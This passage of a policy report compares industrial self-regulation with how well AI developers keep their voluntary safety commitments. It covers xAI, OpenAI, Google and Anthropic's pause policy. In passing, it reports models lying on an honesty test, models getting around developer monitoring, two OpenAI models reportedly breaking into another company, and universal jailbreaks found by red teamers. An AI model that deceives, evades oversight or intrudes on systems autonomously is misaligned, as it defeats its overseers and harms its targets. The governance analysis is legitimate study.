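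King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that a federal government report credited the research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. If so, a published evaluation led an industry to tighten its own rules. The original study's data end in 1996, so they are not evidence that certification cut pollution.

### Does ISO 14001 change what a factory does?

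ISO 14001 had an established market of outside auditors, which Responsible Care lacked at first. Like Responsible Care, it sets no limit on pollution. An EPA official told Potoski and Prakash that large facilities spent about $1 million each on average to get certified.

The main evidence that certification changes a plant's conduct is Potoski and Prakash's 2005 study of roughly 3,700 plants, only 151 of which were certified. They estimated that certification reduced the time a plant spent in breach of clean air rules by about 25 days a year.

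That estimate depends heavily on a statistical correction. Certified plants were in breach 11.4% of the time and uncertified plants 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. The remaining 21 days come from adjusting for the kinds of plant that chose to join. Potoski and Prakash first calculated each plant's chance of joining from factors such as its size, its past record and how often inspectors visited, then used the results to estimate how certified plants would have behaved without the certificate.

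The adjustment works best with a factor that affects whether a plant joins but has no separate effect on whether it obeys the law. Potoski and Prakash used the plant's emissions. They reasoned that clean air rules mostly specify equipment and record-keeping, so a plant with high emissions isn't necessarily breaking them. A sceptic could object that a badly run plant is likely to have both high emissions and poor records. The result held up in several other analyses of the data, so certification probably helped, but the 25-day figure is much less certain.

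Responsible Care mainly attracted the worst performers, but the plants most likely to join ISO 14001 were those in breach about half the time. Their predicted chance of joining was 1.8%, compared with about 1% for plants that were always or never in breach. The worst plants may have found the cost of passing an audit too high. The estimated benefit of joining was somewhat smaller among plants with a perfect record, which had less room to improve.

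Other studies found benefits. In a later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, Prakash and Potoski conclude that ISO 14001 members pollute less on average, as well as complying better. Lim cites 2002 research linking certification to lower air emissions at American electronics plants, but describes the evidence on voluntary programmes in general as inconclusive. For example, electric utilities that joined a programme asking for pledges to cut emissions did not reduce their carbon dioxide any more than other utilities.

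Certification can also hide large differences in how fully companies comply with a standard. *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005) found that ISO-certified firms in China chose how fully to comply, despite annual audits. Their choice depended partly on what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them and what penalties they expected.

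The ISO 14001 findings can be reconciled with King and Lenox's view that self-regulation needs explicit sanctions, even though Potoski and Prakash could find no clear mechanism for punishing members that broke the standard's rules. The two studies measured different outcomes. King and Lenox looked at whether companies cut pollution faster than their competitors, a choice the law mostly left to the companies. Potoski and Prakash looked at whether plants obeyed rules that government inspectors were already enforcing. A better management system can help a plant avoid breaches that the government would punish. An AI laboratory certified under a similar standard would have far fewer legal duties for such a system to help it meet.

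### Promises made under threat

Government inspectors also affect whether companies keep their voluntary promises. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to regulating themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to follow through if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions.

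These findings are compatible. A company that makes a promise to escape an immediate penalty gets what it wants as soon as it promises. Regular inspections continue afterwards, and if competitors face them too, the company is less likely to lose business by keeping its word. Facilities with a history of breaking the law were also significantly less likely to follow through, so self-regulation was least reliable for the companies that most needed to change. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace traditional enforcement.

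Regulators don't inspect or threaten facilities at random, so other differences between them could explain part of the pattern. Still, the study is a warning to any government that tries to get a safety commitment from an AI developer by threatening it once and then leaving it alone.

### Which conditions hold for frontier AI?

King and Lenox end with the hypothesis that self-regulation needs explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders". These outsiders must be able to see what a company is doing and must have no stake in protecting it or damaging a competitor. They could be a regulator, independent certifiers, or even journalists and campaigners with good data.

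Competitors are poorly placed to punish one another. In *Self-Regulation and Antitrust*, Pitofsky warned that companies can use self-regulation to hurt rivals they fear they can't outcompete. He said American courts will not protect a scheme designed to exclude innovative rivals, but he also argued that an exaggerated reading of antitrust law should not block well-intended schemes. An association of AI developers could probably require audits, but would need to be careful about expelling a fast-growing newcomer.

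Like the nuclear industry, frontier AI has few companies, and a serious accident at one could bring stricter laws for all of them. But AI developers are not obliged to pay for each other's accidents, and they compete much harder than electricity companies did in the 1980s. They also set the terms on which outside evaluators get access. The public scorecards that grade them rely largely on what they choose to disclose, whereas INPO's inspectors spend two weeks inside a nuclear plant.

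The table includes limited competition, which Rees noticed, along with the other conditions. INPO met all of them, so its history can't show which were essential. ISO 14001 met only some, and its apparent benefits suggest that outside inspection backed by existing law can help modestly even among thousands of competing firms.

| Condition | Nuclear plants (INPO) | Responsible Care in the 1990s | ISO 14001 | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
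|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Few firms** | Yes | Partly: under 200 | No | Yes: about a dozen |
| **One accident harms all** | Yes: shared costs and public fear | Yes: shared reputation | Mostly no | Partly: reputation and the risk of new laws |
| **Limited competition** | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Inspection** | Yes: INPO staff and peers | Mostly self-assessment | Yes: usually hired auditors | Partly: evaluators the developer invites |
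| **Graded results** | Yes: shown to other chief executives | No | No: certified or not | Partly: scorecards by outside groups |
| **Real sanctions** | Yes: higher premiums, referral to the regulator | No: no expulsions | Weak: possible loss of the certificate | Weak: no industry body can stop a developer's work |
| **Regulator in reserve** | Yes: can close a plant | Partly: existing pollution laws | Partly: existing environmental laws | Partly: some state and EU rules, but no US licence to train a model |

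## Have AI companies kept the standards they adopted?

Nobody inspects AI developers as closely as INPO inspects nuclear plants. Most of the evidence on whether developers keep their promises comes from outsiders comparing what the companies publish with what they signed. This works well for promises such as publishing a report by a certain date, but badly for promises such as protecting a model from theft.

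### Who signed what

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* includes promises to have people inside and outside the company attack new models to find faults, to protect unreleased model weights, and to publish reports on what models can and can't do. Promises about particular models cover only those more powerful than the company's best model when it signed.

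Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the total later reached twenty. This group was more international than the White House signatories and included Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Mistral from France and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, from China. xAI, which had not joined the White House commitments, also signed.

The newest pledge is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. It is too early to judge compliance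 with the Paris Call or with the accord that AI companies signed with the White House in September.

The simplest check on the Seoul commitments is whether each company published the safety framework it promised. METR counted twelve frameworks in December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had not published one. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that none of the three Chinese developers it examined (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek) had published a framework. Of the three, only Z.ai was an original Seoul signatory.

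### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the most systematic check on the White House commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and looked for public evidence on each of the 16 companies. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they used the company's flagship model at the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. The two agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

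The average score was 52%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. The scores also varied a lot between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| **Marking AI-generated audio and images** | 92% |
| **Public reporting on models** | 64% |
| **Research on societal risks** | 55% |
| **Sharing information about risks** | 53% |
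| **Red teaming** | 35% |
| **Helping with society's greatest challenges** | 35% |
| **Rewarding outsiders who report flaws** | 34% |
| **Securing model weights** | 17% |

The top score is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models passed automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84%. The paper scores Palantir inconsistently, which affects the bottom score. If Palantir gets zero, it is one of eleven companies that do and the average is 17%, compared with 23% if it gets full marks.

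Wang and colleagues gave points for securing weights only for evidence the public could verify, so a company that protected its weights but said nothing about it scored zero, the same as one that did nothing. Silence can be sensible, because a detailed description of security measures could help an attacker. Some signatories also mostly didn't develop models, so they had few weights to secure. Still, for each of the three indicators on weights, at least one company disclosed enough to earn the point, so some useful disclosure was possible.

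Some other scores were generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material. The commitments were often so vague that the team gave credit for any constructive step.

The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups signed more than 15 months before they were scored, so the first group's two-month head start probably explains little of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. This is plausible, since the first group included most of the leading American developers, while the second included companies like Adobe and Salesforce.

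Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other signatories. The Forum's published guidance may have helped, but its six members are also large developers that already had more to report. This is the same self-selection problem that complicates the studies of ISO 14001.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, which seems right because a list of a model's abilities also serves as advertising. But only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red teaming had covered all the dangers named in the commitments.

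### What the AI Safety Index adds

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, takes a broader and more opinionated approach. For its Summer 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. They had public documents and news reports up to 3 June, along with the companies' answers to a survey. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. The institute still listed this edition on its home page in early December.

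| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ | D+ |
| **OpenAI** | C+ | C | C+ | B- | D+ |
| **Google DeepMind** | C | C | C | B- | D |
| **Meta** | D | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| **Z.ai** | D | D- | D- | D | F |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | D- | D- | D- | D | F |
| **xAI** | D | F | D | D | F |
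| **DeepSeek** | D | F | F | D- | F |
| **Mistral** | Not graded | F | F | D- | F |

Many of these grades have little to do with whether companies kept their commitments. The "existential safety" grade covers a company's preparations for keeping control of much more capable AI. Nobody has a proven method for that, so a company could keep every commitment and still get an F. The grades for frameworks also depend partly on judgement. Z.ai and Alibaba got a D- without publishing one, and the institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than their own leadership on safety.

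The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached stated danger levels, which the reviewers called "moving goalposts". Some had made the pause depend on what competitors do, and Anthropic removed its core pause commitment in February 2026. Openly rewriting a policy is different from breaking it, but people who relied on the old version lose the same protection either way. Anyone can check this finding by comparing the old policies with the new ones, which makes it easier to verify than a letter grade.

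Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Future of Life Institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. In February 2026 the institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, and low grades help make the case for regulation. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't see whether a few harsh reviewers lowered a company's grade.

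Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights. Its customers decide how to adapt and deploy the models and can add their own safety controls, and an assessment of Mistral alone would miss this. This is a fair point about misuse by ordinary business customers, but it is a weaker defence against the complaint that Mistral hasn't published a full safety framework, because it could publish one whether or not it releases weights.

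Not answering the survey may have lowered some companies' grades here too, because it gave the reviewers less to credit. According to Axios, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, and these four include all three companies that failed. The companies that didn't respond may well also do less about safety.

### xAI's missed deadline and broken limit

Scores across dozens of indicators can obscure whether a company kept a particular promise, so it helps to look also at the work of the Midas Project, the watchdog group, which examines promises one at a time. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives the group's account of several cases. Because the group looks for failures, its cases help show how commitments fail, but not how often.

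The xAI case is the clearest. On 10 February 2025, the company published a draft safety framework that applied only to future models "not currently in development" (xAI, 2025). It planned to release an updated version within three months. Dataconomy's *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline* (2025) reported in mid-May that it had not. In July, xAI released Grok 4 without any safety reports, according to Nolan's *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). The fuller framework is dated 20 August, more than three months after xAI's own deadline and six months after the deadline Gallagher gives for its Seoul commitment.

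Unusually, xAI's August framework set a numerical limit on when the company could release a model. xAI would accept the risk of deploying a system only if its dishonesty rate was "less than 1 out of 2" on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when it has a reason to lie. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), published on 26 August, six days after the framework, reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model.

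xAI's justification was that it had designed the model for coding, so the limit didn't apply. But *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the rule and points out that it had no exception for particular uses. The exception would be an odd one anyway. The limit belonged to xAI's plan for preventing loss of control, and the model card describes software that can edit files and run code by itself. The best argument for xAI is that xAI (2025) introduced its thresholds as ones it "may utilize". That phrase makes the whole framework sound optional, though, and the honesty rule itself was unconditional. This was a plain breach.

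Later models scored closer to the limit. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* reports a dishonesty rate of 47% for that model when it reasons before answering and 63% when it doesn't. Gallagher puts Grok 4.1 Thinking at 49%. Under xAI's limit, a model can lie in almost half of these tests and still pass. According to the LessWrong post, xAI's thresholds are nearly meaningless, and meeting them is little evidence of safety. xAI published a new framework on 31 December 2025 (xAI, 2025) and another in June 2026 (xAI, 2026).

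### OpenAI's disputed wording

The OpenAI dispute is about how to read one table in the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The table lists the dangerous abilities OpenAI tests for, with one column for the risk each creates and another for the safeguards OpenAI will require. When a model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protections against misalignment, in which a model works against its developers' intentions, for "large-scale internal deployment". The column sets no other condition.

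The risk column describes a model that gets around OpenAI's own monitoring. It lists this danger as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project accused the company of skipping the misalignment safeguards and thereby also breaking California's Senate Bill 53. OpenAI comes close to conceding part of the charge in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which says that the company monitored the model's internal use, but not in real time, so the monitoring couldn't prevent harm well enough to meet the standard for a safeguards report.

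OpenAI said it wasn't required to apply those safeguards. It said it had recently realised that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant to require them only for models that also have long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. A spokesperson said that tests and internal experts had supported that conclusion and that the company was confident it had complied with the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

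OpenAI's reading has some basis, because the framework describes the danger these safeguards address as one that requires both abilities. In April 2025, before the dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another LessWrong post, said that High cybersecurity capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards.

But the critics' reading fits the document better. A second table in the framework already calls for a misalignment report when a model combines long-range autonomy with a High ability in any category. If the cybersecurity rule also applied only to models with both, it would add very little. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group whose president sat on the AI Safety Index panel, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

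OpenAI also handled its uncertainty about the two abilities differently. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity, but treated it as High because it couldn't rule that out. It had no reliable test for long-range autonomy, but treated the model as lacking that ability. According to the same system card, US government testers saw the model still finding new results after tens of hours of work on difficult cybersecurity tasks. This makes the precautionary approach look better for both abilities, though it doesn't prove long-range autonomy as OpenAI defines it.

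The Midas Project argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. Instead, OpenAI explained its intended meaning in the document it released with the model. No outside body had the authority to settle the question beforehand.

The argument resumed after two OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) that these models clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were now. Several experts also thought the models had reached the framework's "Critical" level, at which OpenAI is supposed to "halt further development" until it has specified suitable safeguards.

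OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the Critical level. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. Johnston acknowledged that the wording again left room for dispute, because one way to reach the Critical level requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels". The other way, a new kind of attack that a model plans and carries out when given only a general goal, seems closer to what happened. But someone would still have to decide whether the strategy was new and the target well defended.

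### Google's missing week

On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google published no new risk evaluations with it. In its framework, which Gallagher quotes, Google promises evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

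Google first told the Midas Project that Deep Think was running on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model still applied. It later added that it had run further safety evaluations, which confirmed that the update was safe to launch. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* reports that Google corrected its first statement, took the position that the improvement did not trigger the framework's requirements, and said it would share the extra tests.

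A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro along with Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) described the upgraded Deep Think as the new model's technical foundation. If that is right, Google's first answer was wrong, and its customers used an unannounced model for a week while the company pointed to evaluations of an older one.

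Whether Google broke its framework depends on what counts as a material increase. ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles and doesn't test dangerous abilities, and some of the gain over Gemini 3 Pro probably came from the extra thinking time. Still, the promise as Gallagher quotes it refers to performance in general, and more than doubling a score seems to be a material increase.

This case involves both a dispute about wording and late publication. It is milder than the OpenAI case because Google says it ran extra tests before the launch, and it published the new model's card within a week. But this was the second time in a year that Google released a major model or update before publishing its safety information. The first was Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025.

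### Commitments the companies kept

The same companies have kept many other commitments. Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and published Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) the same month. The framework behind the report covers weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation. Google first published it in May 2024 and had updated it twice by the time of the launch. Anthropic has a public page listing what it has done on each of its voluntary commitments, and Wang and colleagues recommend this page as a model for other companies.

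The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Meta's overall grade rose from D to D+, and the reviewers credited the company with describing its risks in more detail. They also said the new frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who makes decisions.

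Most of these commitments involve publishing something or running tests, which companies can do without delaying a release. But xAI's honesty limit would have stopped a release, and OpenAI's misalignment rule, as critics read it, would have restricted how widely its own staff could use a new model. This suggests that companies are less reliable about keeping promises that require holding a model back, although a few disputes chosen by a watchdog are weak evidence for a general rule.

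Companies also keep some promises that take substantial work. GPT-5.3-Codex, the model in the wording dispute, had some of the most thorough outside testing described in these documents. OpenAI gave the US and British government institutes early access, and red teamers spent 3,526 hours attacking one of the model's main safeguards against misuse. They found six "universal jailbreaks", methods that reliably got prohibited answers to all six test requests. OpenAI decided that these were not serious enough to block the release and said it would fix them.

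The British testers needed only about ten hours to write a single message that could defeat the safeguards. With up to 200 attempts per request, the message worked on 78% of a set of prohibited cybersecurity requests. The White House commitments had called for companies to publish the results of such testing, and OpenAI did so even though they were unflattering.

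## Can a company keep a costly safety rule when its rivals do not?

AI companies have struggled most to keep promises that would hold back a model, and competition is an obvious reason. A developer that delays a model while its rivals release theirs may lose customers, staff and its technical lead. The delay may not make the public any safer if a rival soon sells an equally dangerous model. Whether a developer should still keep its safety rule depends on how much it would gain by dropping the rule and what it expects its rivals to do.

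### Two games between two developers

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to keep a costly safety rule. The table gives invented payoffs for one of them, and the other faces the same choices.

| | Rival keeps the rule | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **Game 1: keep it** | 3 | 0 |
| **Game 1: drop it** | 4 | 1 |
| **Game 2: keep it** | 4 | 0 |
| **Game 2: drop it** | 3 | 1 |

Game 1 is a Prisoner's Dilemma like Cihon's. A developer's payoff is always 1 higher if it drops the rule, so in a single round only a penalty above 1 would stop it from doing so, even if it knew that its rival was keeping the rule.

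In Game 2, a developer that drops the rule alone does worse than if both had kept it, perhaps because it fears an accident in its own laboratory more than it values a short lead. Let p be the chance that the rival keeps the rule. Keeping the rule yields 4p on average, while dropping it yields 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. The developer therefore does at least as well by keeping the rule when p is one half or more. Verifying what the other is doing can be enough for both to keep the rule, without any threat of a penalty. But if each thinks the other will probably drop the rule, both drop it and get 1 instead of 4.

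*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety, and each corresponds to a number in this calculation. Trust is p. A shared upside is a high payoff when both keep the rule, and a shared downside is a low payoff when both drop it. Low advantage means a developer gains little by dropping the rule alone, and low exposure means it loses little by keeping the rule alone. For example, if the payoff for keeping the rule alone in Game 2 were 0.5 instead of 0, a developer would keep it when p was only a third.

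Rivals also face this choice repeatedly, so each can punish the other for dropping the rule. Suppose the developers play Game 1 every month for ten months, and each abandons the rule permanently once it notices that the other has dropped it. Each gets a total of 30 if both keep the rule throughout. A developer that drops it in the first month gets 4 a month until its rival reacts and 1 a month afterwards, so it gains only if the rival takes at least seven months to react. Quick detection therefore helps sustain the rule even in Game 1. The threat of punishment is much weaker near the end of the ten months, or if a lead of a few months is enough to win permanently.

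Nobody has measured these payoffs for real developers, and they probably differ between rules. A developer gives up little by sharing news of a security flaw but can lose a great deal by holding back a finished model.

### A race with one winner

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model a race to build AI, won by the first team to finish. Each team has an ability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e (enmity) measures how much a team minds losing.

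Suppose two teams know each other's abilities and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the other team can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − d. Overtaking is worthwhile if s − d is greater than (1 − e)s, the payoff from letting the leader win, where e is the enmity between the teams. This simplifies to s > d/e, so the leader can't choose a safety level above d/e without losing the race. With a lead of 0.2 and the greatest possible enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the safety level rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50%.

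Armstrong and colleagues also found that adding teams can make the race more dangerous and, more surprisingly, that better information about the teams' abilities can too. A team that knows it is only slightly behind can see that it could win by cutting safety. This is compatible with Game 2, where the useful information is about a rival's precautions, not the strength of its models. The race model's results are bleak partly because it leaves out laws and agreements.

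### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic tried to keep a safety rule without waiting for rivals to do the same when it adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the first version, published in September 2023, the company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities (quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). The policy grouped these measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each stricter than the one before.

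The promise had an exception from the start, which Anthropic later broadened. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If it did so, it would invest significantly in asking the US government to act.

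METR recommended a clause of this kind when it first proposed such policies in 2023. It wanted a company to exhaust other options first, then tell its employees, board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own development was no longer safe. A company that had to admit this would think hard before using the clause.

Anthropic could also weaken its promise by redefining the safeguards. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3, which covers help with chemical and biological weapons and the theft of model weights. That month, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it also narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, excluding all sophisticated insiders rather than only those working for a state. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from outsiders misusing one.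 That may be right, but a standard only loosely binds a company that can change it just as it takes effect.

### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

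Version 3.0 separates Anthropic's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections regardless of what its rivals do. Stronger measures, such as security good enough to stop government-backed thieves, are now recommendations, and Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

The new version also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable and does not treat as hard commitments. The Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from Anthropic's models, including some it uses only internally. These reports also contain what remains of the escape clause. If Anthropic goes ahead with a risky model partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it did to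 encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role, the report needs approval from the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest.

An appendix describes three situations in which rivals' conduct would raise Anthropic's own standard.

| Situation | What Anthropic will do | Will it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|
| **It has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model** | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes the lead lasts |
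| **Every rival with such a model has strong safeguards** | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| **One rival has a much better safeguard at similar or lower cost** | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Under version 3.4, a model counts as "highly capable" only if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is dramatically accelerating AI progress. Until then, only the last row applies. The first two rows also require strong evidence about what competitors are building, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. The promise about a clear lead at least makes sense in the race model, where a leader can take precautions in proportion to its lead.

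Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals had weaker ones. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs, or if it is clearly ahead. In Game 2, two developers that follow the old policy both keep the rule and get 4 each, while two that follow the new policy can each wait for the other and stay at 1.

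### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI added its own clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. The clause lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards against a particular danger if it confirms that another developer has built or released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must also judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge it publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

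This clause is narrower than Anthropic's 2024 version in one way: it applies only if the rival already has the dangerous system. But the requirement to stay ahead of the rival sets a weak minimum, because if the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI needs only slightly more. Anthropic instead promises to match the rival with the better safeguard, but it only has to try, and only when the safeguard is affordable. Each company judges for itself whether the conditions hold.

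### Karnofsky's case for the change

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and had helped METR develop the original idea. He says the policies were supposed to push companies to build safeguards, test rules that governments could later adopt, and build agreement about the risks. He says they were never meant to make one careful company pause while others carried on.

Karnofsky's strongest reason is that the old policy made it harder to assess risks honestly. A finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a pause that badly hurt the company, with little visible benefit to the public. He says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models fell short of the thresholds, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions, but he didn't want its risk assessments to depend on resisting that pressure.

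Anthropic reports that on 10 February 2026 it decided Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher. It said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one for AI research. This supports Karnofsky's account of the pressure. A critic could fairly reply that if Anthropic's judgment is biased, someone else should make the decision, and under version 3.0 Anthropic still makes it.

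Karnofsky also thinks the policy's designers expected too much clarity from tests. Anthropic's announcement (2026) gives the example of biological weapons. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. Laboratory trials could give better evidence, but more powerful models arrive before the trials finish. A company that paused on evidence this unclear would have trouble persuading a government or a rival to join it.

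One company may also be unable to implement some of the stricter safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that says stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Karnofsky thought meeting the old policy's higher standards in time would have meant pausing, perhaps for years. He preferred goals that staff could reach with effort, and his best example is the classifiers that block requests about weapons. He believes Anthropic would not have made them as robust without the policy.

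Karnofsky doesn't accept that the industry is in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players prefer mutual restraint to a free-for-all. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see another company's pause as an opportunity. If such a company expects to win an open race, it may not want mutual restraint, and verification alone would not change its mind.

### Did people rely on the promise?

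Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic was right to admit it would not keep the commitment, but argues that it still broke a promise people had relied on. One of those people was Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. When another critic complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, replied that they were "very clear" and that the critic couldn't have read the policy. Hubinger now says he was describing what the conditions were, and never said they wouldn't change.

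Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, argued that Anthropic had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and promote voluntary rules when governments were more willing to consider strict ones. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, partly agreed. He said the policy's first version and many employees' statements had made the commitments look much firmer than they were. He thought this showed "pretty poor judgement and merits criticism", including of himself. He thought the policy had played some role in recruitment, but disputed that it had weakened regulation.

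Karnofsky has replied that critics give few specifics about who relied on the promise or what they planned because of it. That is fair, since most of the evidence comes from a small circle of people who know each other, and nobody has surveyed Anthropic's recruits or investors. But Thomas's admission is hard to dismiss, because he was criticising his own side. His admission also fits the economics of clubs, since Anthropic received some of the reputational benefit as soon as it made the promise, but would have faced the largest cost only when a model crossed one of the higher thresholds.

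Even Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that dropping it was right, but he and Mowshowitz still wanted the company to face consequences for it. Public anger was the only penalty for breaking the promise, and Mowshowitz objects that Karnofsky treats that anger as another reason to avoid firm promises. If other companies reason the same way, public anger will no longer help enforce voluntary commitments, and nothing else does.

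### GovAI's mixed verdict

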